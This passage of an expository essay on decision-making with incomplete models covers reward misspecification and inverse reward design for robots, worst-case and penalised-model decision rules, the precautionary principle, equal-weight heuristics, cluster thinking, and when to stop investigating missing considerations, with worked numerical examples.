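The charity's loss is limited because y can't fall below zero. To see how much this limit matters, suppose the value is −e⁻ˣ − e⁻ʸ, which also has diminishing returns, and x + y is still 10. An even split is worth about −0.01. Maximising x gives about −1 if the minimum for y is 0, −148 if it is −5, and −22,000 if it is −10. The size of the loss therefore depends much more on how low the missing attribute can go than on how important it looks at the start.

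Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example is a system that ranks posts for users. Its designers care equally about ad revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but they score only the first two. The squares of the four amounts can add up to at most 100. The best ranking gives each attribute 5, for a total of 20, while maximising the score gives revenue and engagement 7.07 each and the others zero, for a total of 14.1. The example doesn't quite fit the second theorem, which the paper uses it to illustrate, because a diversity of −3 uses as much of the limit as a diversity of 3. The system therefore gains nothing by pushing an attribute below zero, and the total falls no lower than 14.1.

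The paper considers two remedies. The first is for the robot to keep every unscored attribute exactly as it was, so that any gain in the score is a real gain. This requires identifying those attributes, or finding a way to protect them without identifying them. The second is to keep changing the score so that it counts whatever currently matters most per unit of the limit. For example, the charity starting at x = 1 would score the first programme until the split was even, and then stop. This second remedy guarantees an improvement only if the robot wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough for the person to react. It also requires the person to know what all the attributes are worth, so it doesn't help with a term nobody has thought of.

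*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) places the theorem within research that suggests limiting how strongly an AI system optimises a flawed objective. In the charity example, most of the damage comes from the last few steps, which shows why such limits could work.

### Inverse reward design

Another approach is to treat the score as evidence about what the designer wanted. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of Alice, an engineer who wants a robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. She writes a reward function (a rule that scores the robot's behaviour) for maps that contain only grass, dirt and targets, and trains the robot on them. The robot later encounters lava, which she never considered. If it follows her reward function literally, it may drive into the lava.

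In their method, the robot assumes that

P(Alice's reward function | her true goals) ∝ exp(β × V),

where V is how well her reward function serves her true goals on the training maps, and β is how good she is at writing reward functions. The robot then uses Bayes's rule to work out which goals she might have had. Since the training maps contain no lava, goals that penalise lava explain her reward function just as well as goals that ignore it. The robot learns a good deal about grass and nothing about lava, so the value of lava stays as uncertain as it was in the prior.

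A robot that is uncertain about the value of lava can still drive into it if it maximises expected value. Suppose crossing the lava saves 2 points of travel, and the lava itself could be worth −10, 0 or 10, each with a probability of a third. Crossing then has an expected value of 2, the same as if the robot had set lava to zero, so it crosses. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the robot plan for the worst of the reward functions it considers plausible. Crossing then scores −8, so the robot takes the long way round.

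In the tests, lava covered 5 per cent of the new maps. Robots using this method avoided it reliably when they had a direct signal for each type of terrain. They also avoided it in a harder version with only raw sensor readings and no signal for lava. Every robot did worse when a classifier first sorted each square into grass, dirt or target. The classifier could label lava as the target, which caused problems for robots that took the reward function literally. Robots using this method had to reason about squares that the classifier had already labelled, which made it harder to work out which values were uncertain.

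A drawback of this caution is that the robot would also avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold. Planning for the worst case also depends on the reference point for rewards. If the designer happens to give one action a value of zero under every reward function, the robot picks it unless the alternative is better under all of them. The researchers tried several reference points, and the average from the training maps worked best. They suspected this was because the training and test maps were so similar, and that a different situation might need a different reference point.

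They expected asking the designer to work better than avoiding everything unfamiliar. In *Active Inverse Reward Design*, Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018) had the system ask the designer to compare reward functions, choosing the questions from which it would learn most about her true goals. This substantially outperformed the original inverse reward design method in test environments. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) cites inverse reward design in its study of the wider problem of how to act well when the available data fit more than one reward function.

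## Default rules for acting on an incomplete model

People use default rules when they can't estimate an unknown term or don't have time to try. They prepare for the worst, refuse anything that might bring a nasty surprise, weigh every factor equally, or keep their options open. Similarly, a robot that plans for the worst plausible reward function can avoid lava without knowing lava's reward value.

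Defenders often call such rules robust, which here means that they perform tolerably across many values of the missing term. Suppose that, compared with doing nothing, option A has M = 10 and an R between −30 and 30, while option B has M = 6 and an R between −5 and 5. A's total could be anything from −20 to 40, and B's from 1 to 11. A has the higher score, but B is more robust because it beats doing nothing whatever its R is. A good default rule should also take less effort than the calculation it replaces.

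### Preparing for the worst

Applying maximin to a credal set means choosing the option whose lowest expected value, across all the functions in the set, is highest. The donor used this worst-case rule to choose a wish, worth 6 under every function, over bed nets, which could be worth as little as −60.

Maximin's recommendation depends only on the least favourable function. Suppose the donor first thinks that q, the chance that resources run out if she gives to AMF, is between 0.3 and 0.35. Bed nets are then worth between 7.5 and 15, and maximin recommends them. A friend suggests that q might be 0.5. She finds this far-fetched but can't rule it out, so she adds it to the set. The lowest value for bed nets drops to −15, and maximin now recommends the wish. Her doubts about the suggestion make no difference, because the functions in a credal set have no weights.

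Considering the best case as well doesn't help much. Thorstad and Mogensen (2020), in *Heuristics for clueless agents*, object to the Hurwicz criterion, which scores each option by a weighted sum of its lowest and highest expected values. When a decision might affect the whole future, those extremes involve suffering and flourishing on a galactic scale, and the criterion ignores everything in between.

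### Penalising far-fetched models

The economists Hansen and Sargent, in *Risk, Ambiguity, and Misspecification*, warn that attending only to bad outcomes can lead to extreme policies that do poorly in normal conditions. In the rule they developed, the person starts from a best-guess distribution and imagines an opponent who changes the probabilities to make an option look bad. Each change carries a penalty, equal to a number θ times the relative entropy, which measures how far the new distribution is from the old one. The option's score is the lowest sum of expected value and penalty that the opponent can reach. QuantEcon's *Risk and Model Uncertainty*, an online lecture, shows that this score equals

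−θ ln E[exp(−u/θ)],

where u is the value of the outcome and E is the average under the best guess. The opponent reaches it by multiplying each probability by exp(−u/θ) and rescaling, so the worst outcomes gain the most probability.

Suppose a gamble has a 0.99 chance of 10 and a 0.01 chance of −100.

| θ | Score | Chance of the loss after the opponent's changes |
|---|---|---|
| Infinite (plain expected value) | 8.9 | 1% |
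| 100 | 8.0 | 2.9% |
| 20 | −14.7 | 71% |

The gamble scores higher than a safe option worth zero in the first two rows and lower in the last. The two score the same when θ is about 30. As θ falls towards zero, the gamble's score approaches −100, the worst outcome on the list.

The decision-maker, or an analyst acting for her, has to set θ. One way is to infer it from her other choices, using the link between θ and observable behaviour that Strzalecki establishes in *Axiomatic Foundations of Multiplier Preferences*. Those choices need to include bets with known odds as well as unknown ones, because otherwise a low θ can look like an ordinary dislike of risk.

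Measuring her caution doesn't show whether it is reasonable. The economist Kenneth Kasa, following Hansen and Sargent, therefore limits the opponent to models that could plausibly have generated the data. One test is to assume that the best-guess model and the opponent's model are equally likely to be true, then calculate how often a statistician with the available data would pick the wrong one.

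At the switching point, the opponent's version gives the loss a probability of about 29 per cent instead of 1 per cent. With only five similar gambles as evidence, the statistician would confuse the two versions about 11 per cent of the time, so taking the safe zero is reasonable. With 50, the error rate falls to about 1 in 5,000, and that much caution is hard to justify. QuantEcon's *Doubts or Variability?* discusses error rates of this kind in finance and reports a finding by Barillas and colleagues (2009) that modest doubts about a model can have the same effect on asset prices as a very strong dislike of risk.

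The penalty gives little protection against enormous losses. If the opponent moves all the probability to an outcome with probability p, the penalty is only θ × ln(1/p), which is about 4,600 when θ is 100 and p is 10⁻²⁰. A threatened loss of 10,000 with that probability therefore lowers the score by about 5,400, although it lowers the expected value by only 10⁻¹⁶. A mugger's threats would work even better on someone using this rule than on someone maximizing expected value. For losses with a heavy tail, the score is minus infinity, so the rule is useful only when there is a limit to how bad outcomes can get.

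### Precaution under limited awareness

Both worst-case rules need a list of outcomes, but the precautionary principle is meant to work even when that list may be incomplete. Under a well-known version, the 1998 Wingspread statement, people should take precautions against threats of harm even if science hasn't fully established cause and effect, and whoever proposes an activity bears the burden of proof. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objected that every course of action, including regulation and inaction, carries some risk, so a strong version of the principle forbids them all.

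Grant and Quiggin (2012), in *Bounded awareness, heuristics and the Precautionary Principle*, defend the precautionary principle as a rule of thumb for people who know that they are missing possibilities. A regulator who has seen projects fail for reasons nobody had listed has reason to expect more such failures, even if she can't describe them. If most surprises are unpleasant, the unknown term R tends to be negative for unfamiliar projects, and a calculation based only on known risks makes them look too good.

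In their example, a regulator can approve a project, reject it, or pay for a study first. Suppose the project brings a benefit of 10 and has a 10 per cent chance of causing damage. The regulator thinks the damage would cost 20. She doesn't know that one project in five is of a more dangerous type, whose damage would cost 600. A study costs 1 and reveals the type.

| Policy | Value as she sees it | True expected value |
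|---|---|---|
| Approve without a study | 8 | −3.6 |
| Reject | 0 | 0 |
| Study, then approve only the safer type | 7 | 5.4 |

Grant and Quiggin's strong form of the principle excludes any option that could bring an unpleasant surprise, provided that some secure option exists. This proviso answers Sunstein, because the principle doesn't apply where every option is risky. Here, the regulator rejects the project and avoids an average loss of 3.6. But if the worse damage cost 300 instead of 600, approving without a study would bring an average gain of 2.4, which she would miss by following the strong form. A history of unpleasant surprises doesn't justify the strong form unless the surprises are bad enough to outweigh the benefits.

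The strong form even rules out the study, because paying for it and then rejecting the project leaves her at −1. Grant and Quiggin therefore propose a modified form that allows a risky option if it includes a fallback that limits the loss. They prove that this does better than the strong form if a surprise is less likely than not. In the example, the study gains her 7 if there is no surprise and loses her 1 if there is, so the modified form does better unless the chance of a surprise is above 7 in 8.

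The conservationist can't work any of this out in advance. In her own model the study is a loss of 1, and only her experience of past surprises gives her a reason to run it. The study also has to be able to find the danger. A feeding trial might show that the moth eats native plants, but it won't reveal a hazard that nobody tests for.

The burden of proof affects who pays for studies. If the regulator approves projects by default, a developer has no reason to commission a study, which costs money and can only lead to rejection. If she rejects projects that lack a study, the developer will pay for one when the likely profit is large enough. The cost then falls on the party that gains from the project, but the developer has an incentive to commission a study that is unlikely to find a problem.

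### When equal weights beat estimated ones

Other default rules reduce effort by ignoring information, and sometimes they also improve accuracy. Thorstad and Mogensen explain this with a standard formula for the average squared error of a prediction:

expected error = irreducible error + bias² + variance.

Bias is a model's tendency to predict too high or too low. Variance is how much its predictions would change if someone fitted it to different data. In one example, an analyst predicts how many miles a car will last from its make, model and design. Adding the driver's weight hardly reduces the bias, but it lets the model fit more chance patterns in the data, so its predictions about new cars tend to get worse.

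The same reasoning can favour equal weights. Suppose ten unrelated factors affect an outcome, and their true weights average 1 with a standard deviation of 0.3. Giving every factor a weight of 1 adds 10 × 0.3², or 0.9, to the expected squared error. Estimating the weights from n past cases adds about 10 × s²/n, where s is the standard deviation of the noise in the outcome. If s is 5, estimation adds 2.5 with 100 cases, and it takes about 280 cases to bring that down to 0.9.

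Psychologists discovered the practical importance of this by accident. According to the blog post *The Bias-Variance Tradeoff and Why People Are So Bad at Predicting* (2021), when they began comparing clinicians with statistical formulas in the 1940s, they expected the formulas to set a minimum standard for experts to beat, but the experts usually did worse. Robyn Dawes (1979) showed in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* that even crude formulas could beat the experts. The table gives correlations between predictions and outcomes in three of his examples. The random weights had the right sign but a random size.

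| What people had to predict | Human judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Regression, tested on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis in 861 patients | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Grades of 90 graduate students | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Faculty ratings of 111 graduate students | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

Equal weights beat the judges every time. They beat regression (which estimates the weights from data) in the two small samples but did clearly worse in the large one, as the formula would suggest.

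The economist Jason Collins, in *Heuristics and the bias-variance trade-off*, describes a later competition that covered 20 data sets, on subjects such as school dropout rates and the fertility of fish. One method, "Take the Best", compares two items on the most reliable factor and moves to the next factor only if they tie. Czerlinski and colleagues (1999) found that regression was right 77 per cent of the time on the data used to fit it, but 68 per cent on new data. Take the Best fell from 75 to 71 per cent, and equal weights from 73 to 69.

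Investors face a similar problem when they divide money among assets. In *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification*, DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009) tested 14 ways of calculating the best portfolio on seven sets of data. Each month they estimated the weights from the previous 5 or 10 years of data and recorded the return over the next month. None of the 14 consistently beat an equal split on return relative to risk. For American shares, they calculated that the basic optimising method would need about 3,000 months (250 years) of data to beat an equal split among 25 assets, and about 6,000 months (500 years) for 50 assets.

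Later researchers thought the test was unfair to optimisation. Kritzman, Page and Turkington (2010), in *In Defense of Optimization*, blamed the short samples for producing implausible forecasts, and found that optimised portfolios did better with more sensible forecasts. Kirby and Ostdiek (2012), in *It's All in the Timing*, pointed out that the optimised portfolios had aimed for very high returns, which magnified estimation errors. Tu and Zhou (2011), in *Markowitz Meets Talmud*, combined equal weights with estimated ones and generally got better results than with either alone.

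Psychologists have reached a similar conclusion. Parpart, Jones and Love (2018), quoted by Collins in *In contrast to less-is-more claims, ignoring information is rarely, if ever optimal*, challenged the idea that ignoring information helps. They showed that equal weighting and Take the Best are extreme cases of Bayesian inference, with an infinitely strong prior. In their simulations, priors of intermediate strength did best. It therefore makes sense to start from equal weights when data are scarce, but not to throw away data one already has.

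They also require knowing the direction of each factor's effect. Dawes's judges could be confident that better test scores predict better grades, but the conservationist doesn't know whether the effects on other wildlife are good or bad. If she gives a factor a weight of 1 when the true weight is −1, she is off by 2. If she leaves it out, she is off by only 1.

### Heuristics for clueless agents

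Thorstad and Mogensen apply these ideas to people who believe that most of an action's expected value lies in its long-term effects. Such a person seems to need a model of the far future before she can decide when to get up, and by the time she finished it she would be years late for work. They think the right procedure is clear in three cases:

- With a billion dollars to give away, she should gather a lot of evidence and build detailed models of the long-term effects.
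- With $500, she should let a larger organisation decide if she can, and otherwise use a much simpler model.
- When deciding whether to get out of bed, she should gather no evidence and consider only the near future.

These claims are about procedural rationality, or how to make a decision, and not about which option is best. Someone can pick the right option by an irrational procedure. In one of their examples, Frank buys the shares that maximise his expected utility, but only because voices in his head told him to. They also argue that a person can know which procedure is reasonable without knowing which option is best.

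They give two reasons for using simpler procedures when less is at stake. The first is that simpler procedures take less effort, which Brighton and Gigerenzer (2012), in *Homo heuristicus and the Bias–Variance Dilemma*, call the most common justification for heuristics. The second is the risk of fitting a model to noise. A model of the far future needs many variables and assumptions, and nobody can test it, because nobody has observed the long-term effects of choices such as getting up early.

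The argument about effort is convincing for small decisions, but the argument about accuracy is weaker. In *Why expect “heuristics” to be robust to unknown unknowns?*, DiGiovanni replies that the tradeoff between bias and variance is irrelevant when the model is wrong. That is too strong, since a wrong model can cause bias. But the formula for the tradeoff concerns new cases drawn from the same population as the old ones. Next year's student applicants resemble last year's, while the far future may not resemble anything in the data. The lack of tests also affects simple rules as much as complicated ones. DiGiovanni adds that intuitions about which procedures work well are unreliable when the goal is to improve the far future.

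Paul Christiano argues for simplicity on different grounds. An argument with many steps is more likely to fail somewhere, so he trusts general claims, such as "economic progress is good", more than detailed stories about the future. DiGiovanni agrees that each complicated effect is less likely than a simple one, but points out that there may be many more of them. If each further step halves an effect's probability and doubles the number of possible effects, the effects that take many steps matter as much in total as those that take few.

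### Giving no single model too much weight

Karnofsky's cluster thinking is a compromise between detailed models and simple rules. A cluster thinker looks at a question through several models and gives less influence to those more likely to be missing something important. *Sequence Thinking vs. Cluster Thinking* (2014) contrasts this with following one chain of reasoning to its conclusion.

Suppose a donor has three models. One based on trial data favours bed nets by 10, one based on the record of similar charities favours them by 5, and a speculative model of economic growth counts against them by 1,000. She gives the models weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The weighted average is 6 + 1.5 − 100 = −92.5, so the growth model determines her choice even though she trusts it least. If she instead caps each model's result at 20 in either direction, the total is 6 + 1.5 − 2 = 5.5, and she buys bed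 nets. The growth model still lowers the total, but a more extreme prediction would not lower it further.

This protects her from muggers, and she can do it in an afternoon. But if the growth model is right, she has ignored nearly all of what was at stake. She also has no obvious way to choose the cap, and the result would change if she counted ten versions of the growth model separately and gave each its own cap and weight.

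Karnofsky expects corrections for missing factors to bring estimates closer to what is normal, and he thinks ordinary moral rules, such as "the ends don't justify the means", often lead to unexpectedly good results. DiGiovanni objects that preferring the more reliable models doesn't solve the problem, because even the best model may leave out most of what matters, so a donor still needs a reason to trust its result. That objection is serious for the far future, but for malaria deaths over the next few years, trials provide such a reason.

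### Past success, reversibility and capacity

Some rules for handling missing terms come from what has worked before. The researcher Brian Tomasik imagines an altruist in 1800 who couldn't have foreseen the next two centuries but might have guessed that peace, philosophical reflection and cooperative institutions would help. Perhaps the same things are good choices today. DiGiovanni accepts this as evidence but thinks it is weak. Peace worked because human welfare still depended on familiar social forces and human biology, whereas the welfare of all sentient beings across space may depend on very different things. Whether something worked also depends on the goal. Modern philosophy helped people think about welfare, but someone in 1800 who cared most about saving souls might consider it a disaster.

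Even if weak evidence is better than none, DiGiovanni says that it needn't settle a comparison that is already indeterminate, just as a small bonus didn't make the donor's wish better than bed nets.

The case for avoiding irreversible outcomes is easier to calculate. The conservationist can't recall the moth after releasing it, but if she waits, she can still release it later. Suppose M = 10, and R is equally likely to be 30 or −50. Releasing the moth now has an expected value of zero. If waiting a year would reduce the value by 2 and reveal R, she would release it only if R were 30, so waiting is worth 0.5 × 40 − 2 = 18. If she would learn nothing in that year, she should not wait. Hansen and Sargent likewise reject the idea that uncertainty always favours passivity, because the loss from delay can exceed the value of the knowledge gained.

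Some altruists apply this rule to the far future. They try to prevent extinction or a permanent loss of human control to AI, because such events could happen soon and their effects would last. DiGiovanni regards this as one of the strongest approaches in theory, but doubts that anyone can aim accurately enough. In his example, a project moves 10 percentage points of probability from a future run by AI systems to one run by benevolent people, and 1 point to one run by malevolent people. The change in value is

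0.1 × (benevolent − AI) − 0.01 × (AI − malevolent).

If the first gap is 20 and the second is 50, the project gains 1.5. If the first gap is only 2 and the second is still 50, the project loses 0.3. The project is harmful whenever the second gap is more than ten times the first, and DiGiovanni thinks we understand these futures too vaguely to say whether the second gap is that large.

If we can't choose well now, we could help better-informed people choose later. They may also be wiser and richer, and aware of possibilities nobody has thought of yet. This is the case for building capacity, for example by saving money, doing research or recruiting people who share one's values. DiGiovanni replies that these actions have side effects too. Recruiting people to work on a danger can draw attention to the technology behind it. If a donor saves her money, others may copy her and fail to fund a project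 that couldn't wait.

He concedes that worries about saving money may look like nitpicking, but he says the benefits are equally speculative on the scale he has in mind. On smaller scales, capacity is easier to judge. A health service can use spare beds in many different emergencies and check its records to see how often it has needed them.

### When to stop adding terms

Grant and Quiggin (2008), in *Bounded rationality and small worlds*, ask when a limited picture of the world is adequate for a decision. A person can stop adding terms when the next one isn't worth the effort. As with learning R, the value of adding a term is the chance that it reverses the choice multiplied by the average gain when it does.

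Suppose M = 10, and the next term follows a normal distribution with a mean of zero.

| Standard deviation of the term | Chance that it reverses the choice | Average gain if it does | Value of adding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.3% | 1.9 | 0.04 |
| 10 | 16% | 5.3 | 0.83 |
| 20 | 31% | 12.8 | 4.0 |

If investigating a term costs 0.5, the second and third are worth adding and the first isn't. These figures assume the investigation reveals the term's exact value. A rough study would be worth less.

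Judging terms one at a time can make a person stop too early. Suppose four independent terms each have a standard deviation of 5 and cost 0.2 to investigate. Investigating any one of them alone is worth only 0.04, which is less than it costs. Together, their standard deviation is 10, so investigating all four is worth 0.83 and costs 0.8. It is therefore better to group small terms before deciding whether to ignore them.

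The stakes also matter. If an extra month of research would increase the good a gift does by 5 per cent, it is worth $50 million to the person with a billion dollars to give away and $25 to the person with $500. This supports Thorstad and Mogensen's view that the two donors should use different procedures, even if the same unknown effects are missing from both calculations.

The table can't include a standard deviation for possibilities that nobody has thought of, but a record of earlier searches can provide a rough substitute. If an agency looked for missing considerations in 20 similar decisions and changed its choice in 4, with an average gain of 5 from each change, another search is worth about 1. That estimate will be too high if the earlier searches were unusually lucky, and too low if the new decision is less familiar than the old ones.

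For small decisions, even this calculation may take more effort than it's worth. It is quicker to start with the missing term that has the widest plausible range and stop when the remaining terms couldn't plausibly bring the total below zero. If M is 10 and the remaining terms together are unlikely to be worth less than −6, further work might make the forecast more accurate, but it probably won't change what the person should do.
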